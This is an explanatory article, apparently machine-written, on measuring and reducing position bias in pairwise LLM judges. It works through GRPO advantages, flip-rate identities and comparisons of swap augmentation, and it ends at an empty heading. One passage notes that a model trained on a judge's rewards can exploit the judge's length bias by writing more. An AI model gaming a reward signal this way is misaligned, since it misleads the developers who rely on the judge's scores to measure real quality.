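# Training pairwise AI judges against position bias with order swaps and consistency rewards

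## What a pairwise judge is and how it is trained

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a request and two responses to it, then names the better response. Developers use such judges because many chatbot tasks, such as writing a letter, summarizing a text or giving advice, have no answer key that a program could check against, and human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls the general approach "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. It describes a pairwise judge, which picks one of two answers or declares a tie, and a judge that grades a single answer on its own. Grading may miss small differences that a direct comparison would show, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly as chatbots are added, with ten chatbots making 45 pairs.

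A short prompt for a pairwise judge might read like this:

> Below are a user's request and two responses. Decide which response is better. Explain your reasoning, then finish with one letter, A or B.
>
> Request: How many days does February have in 2028?
>
> Response A: It has 29 days, because 2028 is a leap year.
>
> Response B: It has 28 days, as February always does.

The judge returns its reasoning and then a letter, which should be A in this example. Prompts used in practice are longer. In *J1*, a recipe from Meta for training judges, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) instruct the judge to set out its criteria, compare the two responses in detail and, where it helps, write its own reference answer. They also instruct it not to let the order or length of the responses influence it. They evidently did not expect this instruction to be enough, since they also trained the judge against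 position bias.

The letters A and B refer to positions in the prompt. "A" means whichever response comes first, so swapping the two February answers changes the correct verdict from A to B, even though the answers themselves are the same.

### Where the verdicts go

In a benchmark, two chatbots answer the same questions, the judge compares their answers, and each chatbot's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Developers can also use the judge's verdicts in place of human preference labels when training another model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that AI rankings of candidate answers greatly reduce the cost of human annotation but also introduce the ranking model's biases, including position bias, into the data.

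The judge can also help train another model, with each verdict used as a reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this use, in which the order of the two responses is randomised each time the trainer collects a reward. A judge can similarly oversee a finished model by choosing which of the model's several draft answers to release.

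If mistaken verdicts affect a benchmark score, anyone who doubts the score can rerun the comparisons. But a model trained on the judge's rewards will drift towards whatever the judge favours, and by the time anyone checks, that preference is already part of the model's behaviour.

### Position bias and length bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, defines it in nearly the same way. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared an answer from its predecessor GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller chatbot. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and preferred it. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's.

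Length bias is a preference for the longer response beyond what its quality warrants. An answer is often longer for a good reason, so to isolate the bias, Zheng and colleagues (who call it verbosity bias) lengthened answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the items without adding any information, then placed the reworded list before the original, so five items became ten. A judge that prefers the lengthened answer shows length bias.

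An order swap presents the same two responses again in the opposite order, which changes each response's position but not its length. A judge that always writes A will choose a different response after the swap. Metrics of position bias count such contradictions, which can be detected without knowing which response is better. A judge that always picks the longer response will choose the same one both times, so these metrics count no contradiction, even though the judge is wrong on every pair where the shorter response is better.

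A model trained on the judge's verdicts can exploit length bias by changing how much it writes, but it can't exploit position bias because it doesn't control which slot its response appears in. When the order is random, position bias mostly adds noise to the model's rewards.

### Where the correct verdict comes from

To show that the judge is wrong to favor the longer response, the trainer needs a label that records which response is better. One source of labels is human preference. On Chatbot Arena, a voting platform built by Zheng and colleagues, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the response they prefer. Other datasets come from paid annotators, who often write a sentence or two explaining their choice. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objective tasks from subjective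 ones. On objective tasks, such as mathematics, one criterion decides the verdict and the judge only has to apply it carefully. On subjective tasks, the verdict depends on which criteria the judge uses and how it weighs them. Human labels are most useful on subjective tasks, where nothing else is available, but they are also least certain there, since two careful readers may weigh the criteria differently. If the voters favor long answers, a judge trained on their labels will learn to favor them too.

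Questions with checkable answers avoid the dispute over which response is better. For *J4R*, a judge-training method from Salesforce, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled answers to mathematics and logical-reasoning questions from several models, checked the final answers, and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. They discarded questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, since those yield no pair. The resulting label is about as reliable as the answer key, but it covers only the final answer, which a solution can get right through faulty reasoning.

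A trainer can also deliberately create the worse response. For open-ended requests, which have no answer key, Whitehouse and colleagues had a language model write a "noisy" variant of the original request and then answer the variant. Suppose the request is for a packing list for a week in Norway in January, and the variant leaves out the month. The answer to the variant may be fluent and sensible but omit thermal layers. The trainer labels it the worse response to the original request without needing a human to compare the two. Their training set of about 22,000 pairs combines 17,000 of this kind, built on real conversations with ChatGPT, with 5,000 mathematics pairs in which the worse response has a wrong final answer. A weakness of this method is that the label is based on how the pair was made, and nobody checks each pair to confirm that the degraded response is worse.

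The label, whatever its source, marks which response is better. The trainer converts it to a letter, A or B, only after deciding which response goes first. If the better response came first in every training example, a judge could learn to write A regardless of what the responses contain.

### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a prompt and a target text, and trains it to assign a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. The target can be just the verdict. *MENLO* (2025), a study of judging response quality in 47 languages, fine-tuned its judges this way to predict grades without written reasoning. If the judge is to reason first, the target must also include the reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the common approach of collecting judgments from a teacher model and training the new judge to imitate them.

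Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two target texts for each prompt, one to prefer and one to reject. For a judge, the prompt contains the two responses being compared, and the target texts are two judgments of that pair, for example one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected judgments, measured relative to a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the judge from before training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. DPO needs no separate reward model because one can recover an output's reward from the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

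SFT and DPO usually train a judge on text collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgments during training. Each sampled output is called a rollout and receives a reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of tokens that led to a higher reward than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to a lower one. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in the favoured direction. When applied to language models, PPO usually estimates the expected reward with a second network, the value model, which is trained alongside the judge.

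Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. According to the paper, the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. It keeps PPO's clip, along with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Hong and colleagues (September 2026) call reinforcement learning of this type the dominant approach to training judges, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

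### One GRPO group by hand

Suppose the trainer samples eight rollouts from the judge on the February prompt, with the verdicts A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A. The label is A, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75. Each correct rollout lies 0.25 above it and each wrong one 0.75 below. The squared distances add up to 6 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625 = 1.5. Dividing by eight gives 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The advantage of a rollout is

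advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

which comes to 0.25/0.433 ≈ +0.58 for the six correct rollouts and −0.75/0.433 ≈ −1.73 for the two wrong ones. The update makes the text of the six more likely and the text of the two less likely. The advantages sum to zero, so the rarer outcome gets the larger push.

The reward depends only on the final letter, and every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If one rollout chose A after checking that 2028 is divisible by four, and another chose A because it came first, both get an advantage of +0.58. A reward computed from one order is the same for both rollouts. Consistency rewards are meant to address this problem by depending on the verdicts in both orders.

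The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Correct verdicts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the values in the standard deviation column also scale the updates. With rewards of 0 and 1, and leaving aside the clip and the penalty, the update for a prompt equals the standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the average correct rollout and the average wrong one. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when the rollouts are split evenly between correct and wrong. Of the two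 variants in the title, Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the February group would be +0.25 and −0.75, and DAPO discards groups in which the standard deviation is zero.

Those groups are the top and bottom rows of the table. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes the advantage exactly zero. Such groups can be common. A judge that is right 90% of the time on a prompt will produce eight equal rewards in about 43% of its groups for that prompt (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸).

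The judge that always writes A gets a reward of 1 on all eight rollouts when the correct February answer comes first, and 0 on all eight when the answers are swapped. If the trainer computes advantages separately for each order, the rewards in both groups have a standard deviation of zero, so they do not push the judge away from its position bias, even though that bias is as extreme as possible.

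## Measuring position bias before training

Before writing a reward against position bias, a trainer needs to know how often the judge changes its verdict when the responses swap positions, and whether it favors the first or second position. Judging each pair twice, once in each order, is enough to measure both. If the pairs are labeled with the better response, the trainer can also measure how much the bias lowers accuracy.

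### Sorting the pairs

The trainer runs every pair in both orders, with the same prompt and settings, and converts the judge's answer, A or B, back to the response it names. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a statistical method for combining conflicting human and AI judgments, gives the rule for the swapped order: A becomes B, B becomes A, and a tie stays a tie. Without this step, a judge that writes A both times would look consistent even though it chose a different response each time.

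Each labelled pair then falls into one of three classes. The judge is right in both orders, wrong in both, or right in only one, which is a flip. The shares of pairs in these classes are the consistent accuracy, the consistently wrong rate and the flip rate.

A flipped pair always contains exactly one correct verdict, because the judge has named each response once. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, make this point in a footnote, and a useful identity follows from it. A pair that the judge gets right twice contributes two correct verdicts out of two, a flipped pair contributes one, and a pair it gets wrong twice contributes none. Averaging over all pairs gives

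mean accuracy = consistent accuracy + ½ × flip rate

Suppose the judge compares each of 100 pairs in both orders. It gets 45 pairs right twice, gets 25 wrong twice, and flips on 30, which means it is right once on each of those. That makes 90 + 30 = 120 correct verdicts out of 200, so its mean accuracy is 60%. This equals the 45% of pairs it gets right twice plus half of the 30% it flips on.

Two judges can have the same 60% accuracy, averaged over both orders, but very different position bias. Out of 100 pairs, one might get 60 right in both orders and 40 wrong in both, which shows no position bias. Another might get 20 right in both orders and change its verdict on the other 80 when the order is swapped. The flip rate alone isn't enough either, since the first judge has a flip rate of 0% and is still wrong on 40 pairs. A trainer needs two of these measures, such as accuracy and flip rate,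 to calculate how many pairs the judge gets right or wrong in both orders.

It also helps in reading published results. Xu and colleagues report consistent accuracy and swap consistency but not mean accuracy. They started training from an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, which had a consistent accuracy of 49.14% and a swap consistency of 68.86% on JudgeBench. This benchmark has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from a strong model to the same difficult question. The judge was therefore right in both orders on 172 pairs, wrong in both on 69, and flipped on 109. If every output contained a verdict, its mean accuracy was 64.7%, so nearly two-thirds of its individual verdicts were right, although its consistent accuracy could be mistaken for chance performance.

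### Unreadable outputs and ties

The identity holds only when every output yields a verdict, so it can also be used to check for missing verdicts. Suppose that, of 100 pairs, the judge gets 40 right in both orders, flips on 30, gets 20 wrong in both orders, and on the last 10 gives a correct verdict in one order and an unreadable output in the other. If the scoring program treats unreadable outputs as wrong, the mean accuracy is (80 + 30 + 10)/200 = 60%. But the program finds only 30 flips, so the identity gives 40 + 15 = 55%. The five-point gap shows that some outputs had no verdict. If the program instead counted every mismatch as a flip, any pairs with one wrong and one unreadable output would make the identity's result higher than the mean accuracy.

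Missing verdicts can badly distort a score. Xu and colleagues flag two of the judges they tested for systematic problems with output format. One of them, RM-R1-Distill-7B, had a consistent accuracy of 16.29% on JudgeBench, but this score alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from bad judgment.

Flip rates measured after dropping the affected pairs may not hold for the dropped ones, so a trainer should report how many were dropped. Shaik and colleagues kept only pairs on which all four of their judges followed the required format in both orders. This left 534 of 620 JudgeBench pairs and 1,802 of 2,400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. Most of the MT-Bench losses came from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B.

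Ties cause a similar difficulty because researchers count them differently. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, treat a tie in one order and a winner in the other as an inconsistency. Xu and colleagues, following JudgeBench's convention, count such a pair as correct if the winner is the right one. A two-way prompt avoids the problem but forces the judge to choose between responses that may be equally good.

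### Which way the judge leans

The flip rate measures instability and leaves out direction. To find the direction, the trainer divides the flips into those where the judge picked the first response both times and those where it picked the second both times. On every pair without a flip, the judge chose the same response in both orders, so it chose the first slot once and the second slot once. These pairs cancel out. Only flips can move the overall share of first-slot verdicts away from 50%, which gives

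share of first-slot verdicts − 50% = ½ × (always-first flips − always-second flips)

with both kinds of flip expressed as shares of all pairs. If 24 of the 30 flips in the example went to the first response and 6 to the second, the judge chose the first slot 59% of the time. If they split 15 to 15, the share would be exactly 50%, and the judge would still have changed its mind on 30 pairs.

A single order can't give the same information. If a judge picks the first response 59% of the time in one order, the better responses may simply have come first more often. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a small model of the judge. Write θ for how strongly the judge prefers response A on its content, and β for the pull of the first slot. The log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are then

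A shown first: 2θ + 2β

B shown first: 2θ − 2β

Adding the two log-odds and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. With log-odds of +3 and −1, for example, θ is 0.5 and β is 1. The judge mildly prefers response A, but the effect of position is twice as large, so the judge is more likely to choose whichever response comes first. The first order alone would tell the trainer only that θ + β = 1.5, which isn't enough to determine either value.

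The model uses one β per judge for all pairs, which is a strong assumption. Shaik and colleagues note that a flip may come from a steady preference for one slot or from an order effect specific to that comparison. A judge could favour the first slot on some kinds of request and the second on others, and its average β would then be close to zero. Swapping the order also changes the letter attached to each response, so separating the effects of letter and position takes a further test.

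### Coin tosses and fixed habits

Four imaginary judges show how the measures fit together.

| Judge | Right twice | Flipped | Wrong twice | Mean accuracy | First slot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every verdict | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Always picks the second response | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
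| Ignores position, misjudges 40% of pairs | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The first three have the same mean accuracy and are equally useless, but the coin-tosser gets a quarter of the pairs right in both orders by luck. A consistent accuracy of 25% is therefore chance level, and a score well below it suggests missing verdicts or a strong lean towards one slot.

The flip rate that chance alone can produce also has an upper limit. If a judge ignores position and picks response A with probability p, independently in each order, it flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use this bound to show that noise cannot explain their results. They had judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare those families' answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 judgments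 in all. The judges flipped on 55.4% of pairs overall, and Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8%.

Their figures also reveal the direction. The judges chose the first response 77.8% of the time, which is 27.8 points above half. By the formula above, always-first flips must have exceeded always-second flips by about 55.6% of all pairs. That is essentially the whole flip rate, so nearly every reversal on this panel went to the first slot. (The small excess over 55.4% presumably comes from ties, which the judges could declare.)

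The flip rate gives only an upper bound on position bias. A flip rate of 30% is as consistent with noise as with a judge that picks the first response on every hard pair.

### Whether a flip is a guess

Xu and colleagues interpret flips as a sign that the judge "is randomly guessing, rather than substantively assessing". This matters for training because a trainer would handle random guessing differently from a habit of favoring one position.

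One way to test the claim is to give the judge the same pair twice in the same order. Shaik and colleagues did this with 100 JudgeBench pairs and four judges. Repeating the order changed no verdicts, while swapping it changed between 19 and 47 per judge. The flips therefore did not come from randomness in sampling. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges always took the most probable next token, so their verdicts had almost no opportunity to vary. A judge that cannot tell which response is better could still pick one for some trivial reason, and pick it again whenever it is given the identical prompt.

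The direction of the flips is more informative, because a judge that is guessing should favor each slot about equally often. Zhang and colleagues counted flips for three judges comparing summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. GPT-4o-mini's count was 273 to 27, which is also far too uneven to be explained by guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closer to an even split, at 68 to 38, but chance would usually produce a smaller gap.

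The claim still holds in one sense. On these pairs, the content influenced the judge's choice less than the order did, so one might reasonably say that the judge had not assessed them. But the counts rule out random choice, at least for two of the three judges.

Accuracy on flipped pairs does not distinguish guessing from position bias. Shaik and colleagues report that their judges' verdicts in the original order were right on 47–51% of flipped pairs and on 60–69% of the others. The first range is consistent with guessing, but a judge that always picks the first response would also score about 50% if the better response came first half the time. The second range deserves more attention, because it means that when the judges chose the same response in both orders, they were still wrong on 31–40% of pairs.

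Shaik and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict flips from the judge's internal activations just before its verdict in the original order. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% by chance. So flips are partly predictable without running the swap. This is again compatible with both accounts, since a judge's lack of preference might well leave some trace in its activations.

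Suppose the 30 flips in the earlier example came from random guesses. Two random guesses agree half the time, so the judge must have been guessing on about 60 pairs, and about 15 of the 45 pairs it got right twice were luck. If training makes it repeat the same guess in both orders, the 30 flips become roughly 15 pairs right twice and 15 wrong twice. Consistent accuracy rises from 45% to 60% and the flip rate falls to zero, while mean accuracy stays at 60%. A trainer who records only consistent accuracy or only the flip rate would take this for a large improvement, even though the judge is no better at identifying the better response.

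In reinforcement learning the judge samples its verdicts, so some disagreement will come from sampling alone. The trainer should therefore run the same-order repeat with the sampling settings used in training, and compare how often the verdicts disagree in the repeat with how often they disagree in the swap.

### How often judges flip

Zheng and colleagues documented position bias in 2023, and *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, showed that changing the order of responses could alter how the compared models ranked. Both studies used judges that are now several generations old, and more recent measurements of the bias vary widely.

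| Judge | Material | Verdict changed after swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Feng and colleagues, 1,120 pairs, ties possible | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | same | 44.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | same | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2 | Awuni and colleagues, 194 prompts, ties possible | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Shaik and colleagues, JudgeBench / MT-Bench | 50.4% / 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | same | 31.5% / 17.2% |
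| Qwen3-8B | same | 37.3% / 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same | 40.3% / 19.2% |

The rows from different studies are not directly comparable because their prompts, pairs and treatment of ties differ. Feng and colleagues' figures come from a sample they drew while building SAGE, a test suite that assesses judges without human labels. A judge that ignores position and chooses at random among three verdicts can disagree with itself on at most two-thirds of pairs, or at most half if it has only two verdicts. Llama3-8B's 76.2% exceeds even the higher limit, so order must have influenced its verdicts.

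Larger judges generally show less position bias, but they still have some. The smallest Qwen3 model flipped most often, but on JudgeBench the 8B model flipped more than the 4B. Most of the judges in the table are small open-weight models, the kind researchers usually train as judges. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best performers in Feng and colleagues' study, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

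### Not always the first response

Position bias can favour either the first or the second option. Awuni and colleagues' panel heavily favoured the first, while all three of Zhang and colleagues' judges chose the second summary more often. Zhang and colleagues report these choices as counts without a total, but their main experiment used 1,000 pairs. If the counts have the same base, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on about 79% of pairs. Their prompt asked for a single letter with no reasoning, which may have made the judges more prone to position bias than if they had first compared the responses in writing.

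*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight judges and estimated how much each favoured the version labelled A or B after accounting for other factors. Most of the judges leaned towards B. Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards A, and GPT-5.4 was the only judge with no clear lean in either of the two test conditions.

The same model can appear to favor the first response in one study and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, whereas on Zhang and colleagues' summaries, its flips favored the second slot ten times as often as the first. The comparison is loose, because the first response may sometimes have won by being better, and 29 questions is a small sample. Still, a trainer has little reason to assume that a position bias measured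 with one prompt and one kind of material will hold for another. Simply adding weight to the second response would have made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse.

### Harder comparisons, more flips

Xu and colleagues plotted the swap consistency of 11 judges on four benchmarks: one on helpfulness and safety, one on long answers to open questions, one on summaries, and JudgeBench. Consistency fell as the tasks became harder and was very poor on JudgeBench's reasoning problems. Shaik and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since every judge they tested flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

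These benchmarks differ in subject and response type as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Feng and colleagues come closer by using the same 650 questions for an easy set and a hard set, each with six answers per question. The easy set's answers came from six models, ranging from Gemini-2.5-Pro to a Llama model with one billion parameters, so they varied widely in quality. The hard set's answers all came from Gemini-2.5-Flash and were closer in quality. Every judge was less consistent on the hard set, with roughly three times as much inconsistency. People also found the hard set more difficult, with annotators taking 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3. Human judges were inconsistent on as many as a third of pairs in complex tasks.

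Zhang and colleagues' model may explain why this happens. If a judge always gives its likelier verdict, it flips exactly when the effect of the slot (β) is larger in absolute value than the difference it sees in the content (θ). A judge with a constant β will therefore flip rarely on pairs with an obvious winner and often on close ones. Because the flip rate depends on both the judge and the test set, an easy test set can hide a strong position bias.

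For a judge that will supply rewards, pairs close in quality matter most. Feng and colleagues designed their hard set to resemble reinforcement learning, where the judge has to choose between drafts by the same model. Anyone training a judge for a similar use should measure position bias on such drafts and use the same set again after training. Otherwise, the flip rate may drop only because the second set is easier.

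### How many pairs are enough

A flip rate measured on a sample carries an error. For a flip rate f on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

JudgeBench has 350 pairs. At a flip rate of 26%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74/350), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 21% and 31%. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,850 pairs.

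The direction of the bias is harder to measure because only flips provide evidence about it. With 350 pairs and a 26% flip rate, there are 91 flips. A split of 56 to 35 between the first and second slots would be just uneven enough to distinguish from chance, and it would raise the share of first-slot verdicts to only 53%.

When the trainer compares the judge before and after training on the same pairs, only pairs that flip in one measurement but not the other affect the difference in flip rate. Suppose 40 of the 350 pairs flip only before training and 24 flip only after it. The flip rate falls by 16/350, or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(40 + 24)/350, or 4.5 points, so the apparent improvement is barely distinguishable from no improvement.

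These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, which is often false. Shaik and colleagues' 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons come from only 79 questions, and a question that is hard for the judge in one pair is likely to be hard in others. They therefore computed their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, each with all its pairs. A trainer who builds many pairs from each request should do the same, because treating the pairs as independent would understate the margin of error.

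## Training on both orders without a consistency reward

The simplest remedies for position bias adjust the training data but not the reward. A trainer can control which slot holds the better response, show the judge each pair in both orders, or discard labels that change after a swap. A slightly more complex method adds a term to the training loss that increases with the difference between the judge's answers in the two orders.

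### Balancing and shuffling

Balancing means putting the better response first in exactly half of the training examples. It adds no training time, and a judge that always writes A then earns a reward on only half of the examples. Shuffling, which orders each pair at random, has nearly the same effect on a large dataset. With 10,000 pairs, the share with the better response first will usually be within one percentage point of 50%. With 100 pairs it can be off by ten points, so a trainer who mixes several sources should balance each one separately. Otherwise the judge might learn, for example, that A is usually right when the request is about mathematics.

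*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* presents Rubric-ARM, a framework that alternates between training two models. One writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for each request, and the other judges responses against it. The researchers shuffle the responses while training the judge and credit this with greatly reducing position bias.

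### Why a reward for accuracy does so little

Balanced data removes the advantage of always picking one slot, but it doesn't necessarily penalize doing so. Suppose the judge can't tell which of two responses is better and picks the first with probability p. It is right with probability p when the better response comes first and 1 − p when it comes second, so its average accuracy is one half for any p. Under an accuracy reward, a judge that picks the first response 95% of the time on such pairs gets the same average reward as one that picks each response half the time.

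On pairs where the judge does have a preference, the model of content (θ) and position (β) from the previous section predicts that removing position bias can raise or lower accuracy. With θ = 0.5 and β = 1, the judge picks the response it prefers 95% of the time when that response comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 61%. With β = 0, it would pick that response 73% of the time in either order. Removing the bias therefore raises accuracy from 61% to 73% if the judge prefers the better response, but lowers it from 39% to 27% if it prefers the worse one.

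If the judge prefers the better response on 60% of such pairs, removing the bias raises overall accuracy by only 2.4 points. At 50%, it gains nothing. This is a simple model, but it suggests that an accuracy reward gives the judge the least incentive to remove the bias on the hardest comparisons, where judges flip most.

### Including each pair twice

A trainer can go further by including every pair in both orders and switching the label between A and B in the second copy. Each letter is then correct once for every pair, so nothing about the pair apart from its order predicts the correct letter. JudgeLM, a family of fine-tuned judges from 2023, used this method under the name swap augmentation. Xu and colleagues also cite *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023) and *OffsetBias* (2024) as earlier examples.

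Including each pair in both orders doubles the number of examples, and therefore the training time unless the trainer samples fewer rollouts for each. Under standard GRPO, each copy has its own group of rollouts and its own average reward, and the reward for one copy doesn't depend on the verdict for the other. Given two pairs, a judge that changes its choice on both when the order is swapped earns the same total reward as a judge that gets one pair right in both orders and the other wrong in both, because each gets two of the four verdicts right.

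To measure the effect of training on both orders, Whitehouse and colleagues trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter (8B) judge without a consistency reward. One was trained on a single random order of each pair, and the other on both orders, with the two copies in the same batch. They tested both versions on JudgeBench and on the much larger PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers.

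| Benchmark | Training data | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order | Consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| PPE Correctness | One random order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| PPE Correctness | Both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| JudgeBench | None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 67.4% | 42.3% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
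| JudgeBench | One random order | 48.3% | 59.4% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| JudgeBench | Both orders | 63.1% | 51.4% | 42.0% | 27.7% |

On PPE Correctness, training on one random order lowered the flip rate by 7.4 points. Adding the second order had no visible effect, leaving the rate 0.1 points higher. If its pairs were independent, the benchmark would be large enough for a difference of a little over one point to be detectable.

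The JudgeBench result looks better, but the drop of 5.2 points is only 18 pairs. By the paired calculation in the previous section, the drop is distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 86 pairs flipped for only one of the two judges, and the published totals don't give that number. Given the result on the larger benchmark, it would be rash to conclude that duplication generally reduces flips.

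The accuracies in each order also suggest that training reduced the judge's position bias without removing it. The untrained model scored 25 points higher on JudgeBench in the original order than in the swapped one. After training, the gap was about 11 points with either dataset, but the favored order differed between the two. Both of these gaps are larger than sampling error would usually produce. The direction of the remaining bias seems to have been partly due to chance in the training run.

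Using a larger model made more difference than adding a second copy of the data. Whitehouse and colleagues' 70B judge, also trained on both orders, flipped on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs, compared with 36.8% for the 8B judge.

### More consistent, but no more accurate

Xu and colleagues compared balancing against duplication, starting from CompassJudger-7B. They report that its developers had already trained it on balanced data, yet it still flipped on 31% of JudgeBench pairs. They trained each version on the same 10,000 or so reasoning pairs, and also tried SFT and DPO. The last two columns of the table below follow from the two before them, assuming every output contained a verdict.

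| Training | Training time | Consistent accuracy | Swap consistency | Consistently wrong | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | – | 49.14% | 68.86% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| SFT, balanced | – | 42.86% | 62.86% | 20.0% | 61.4% |
| DPO, balanced | – | 46.57% | 68.29% | 21.7% | 62.4% |
| GRPO, balanced, 32 rollouts | 1× | 52.00% | 73.43% | 21.4% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, duplicated, 16 rollouts | 1× | 51.14% | 76.00% | 24.9% | 63.1% |
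| GRPO, duplicated, 32 rollouts | 2× | 51.71% | 77.71% | 26.0% | 62.9% |

Xu and colleagues describe the GRPO results as gains in both accuracy and consistency, but by accuracy they mean consistent accuracy. Duplication with twice the training time reduced the number of flipped pairs from 109 to 78. The judge got nine more pairs right in both orders and 22 more wrong in both orders. Its mean accuracy fell by almost two points. That drop is within the error for 350 pairs, but mean accuracy shows no sign of the improvement suggested by consistency and consistent accuracy.

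The results were similar on the second benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, which is about four times as large. Duplication at double the training time cut the flip rate from 31.4% to 22.1%. Consistent accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.0%, but the consistently wrong rate also rose, from 30.9% to 35.9%. Mean accuracy barely changed, from 53.4% to 53.0%. The removed flips divided almost evenly between right and wrong, which closely resembles the behavior of the imaginary judge in the previous section that learned to repeat its guesses.

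Balancing performed about as well as duplication and took less training time. On ReasoningJudgeBench, it reached a consistent accuracy of 41.3%, a swap consistency of 75.5%, and a mean accuracy of 53.6%. When Xu and colleagues held training time equal by halving the rollouts per copy, duplication did worse than balancing on this benchmark, with a consistent accuracy of 38.8% and a swap consistency of 71.6%.

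Smaller groups may be part of the reason. A group produces no update when all its rewards are equal. If a judge is right 90% of the time on a prompt, all its verdicts will be correct in about 19% of groups of 16 but only 3% of groups of 32. A trainer with a fixed budget therefore has little reason to prefer duplication unless a later step uses the link between the two copies.

### The losses from SFT and DPO

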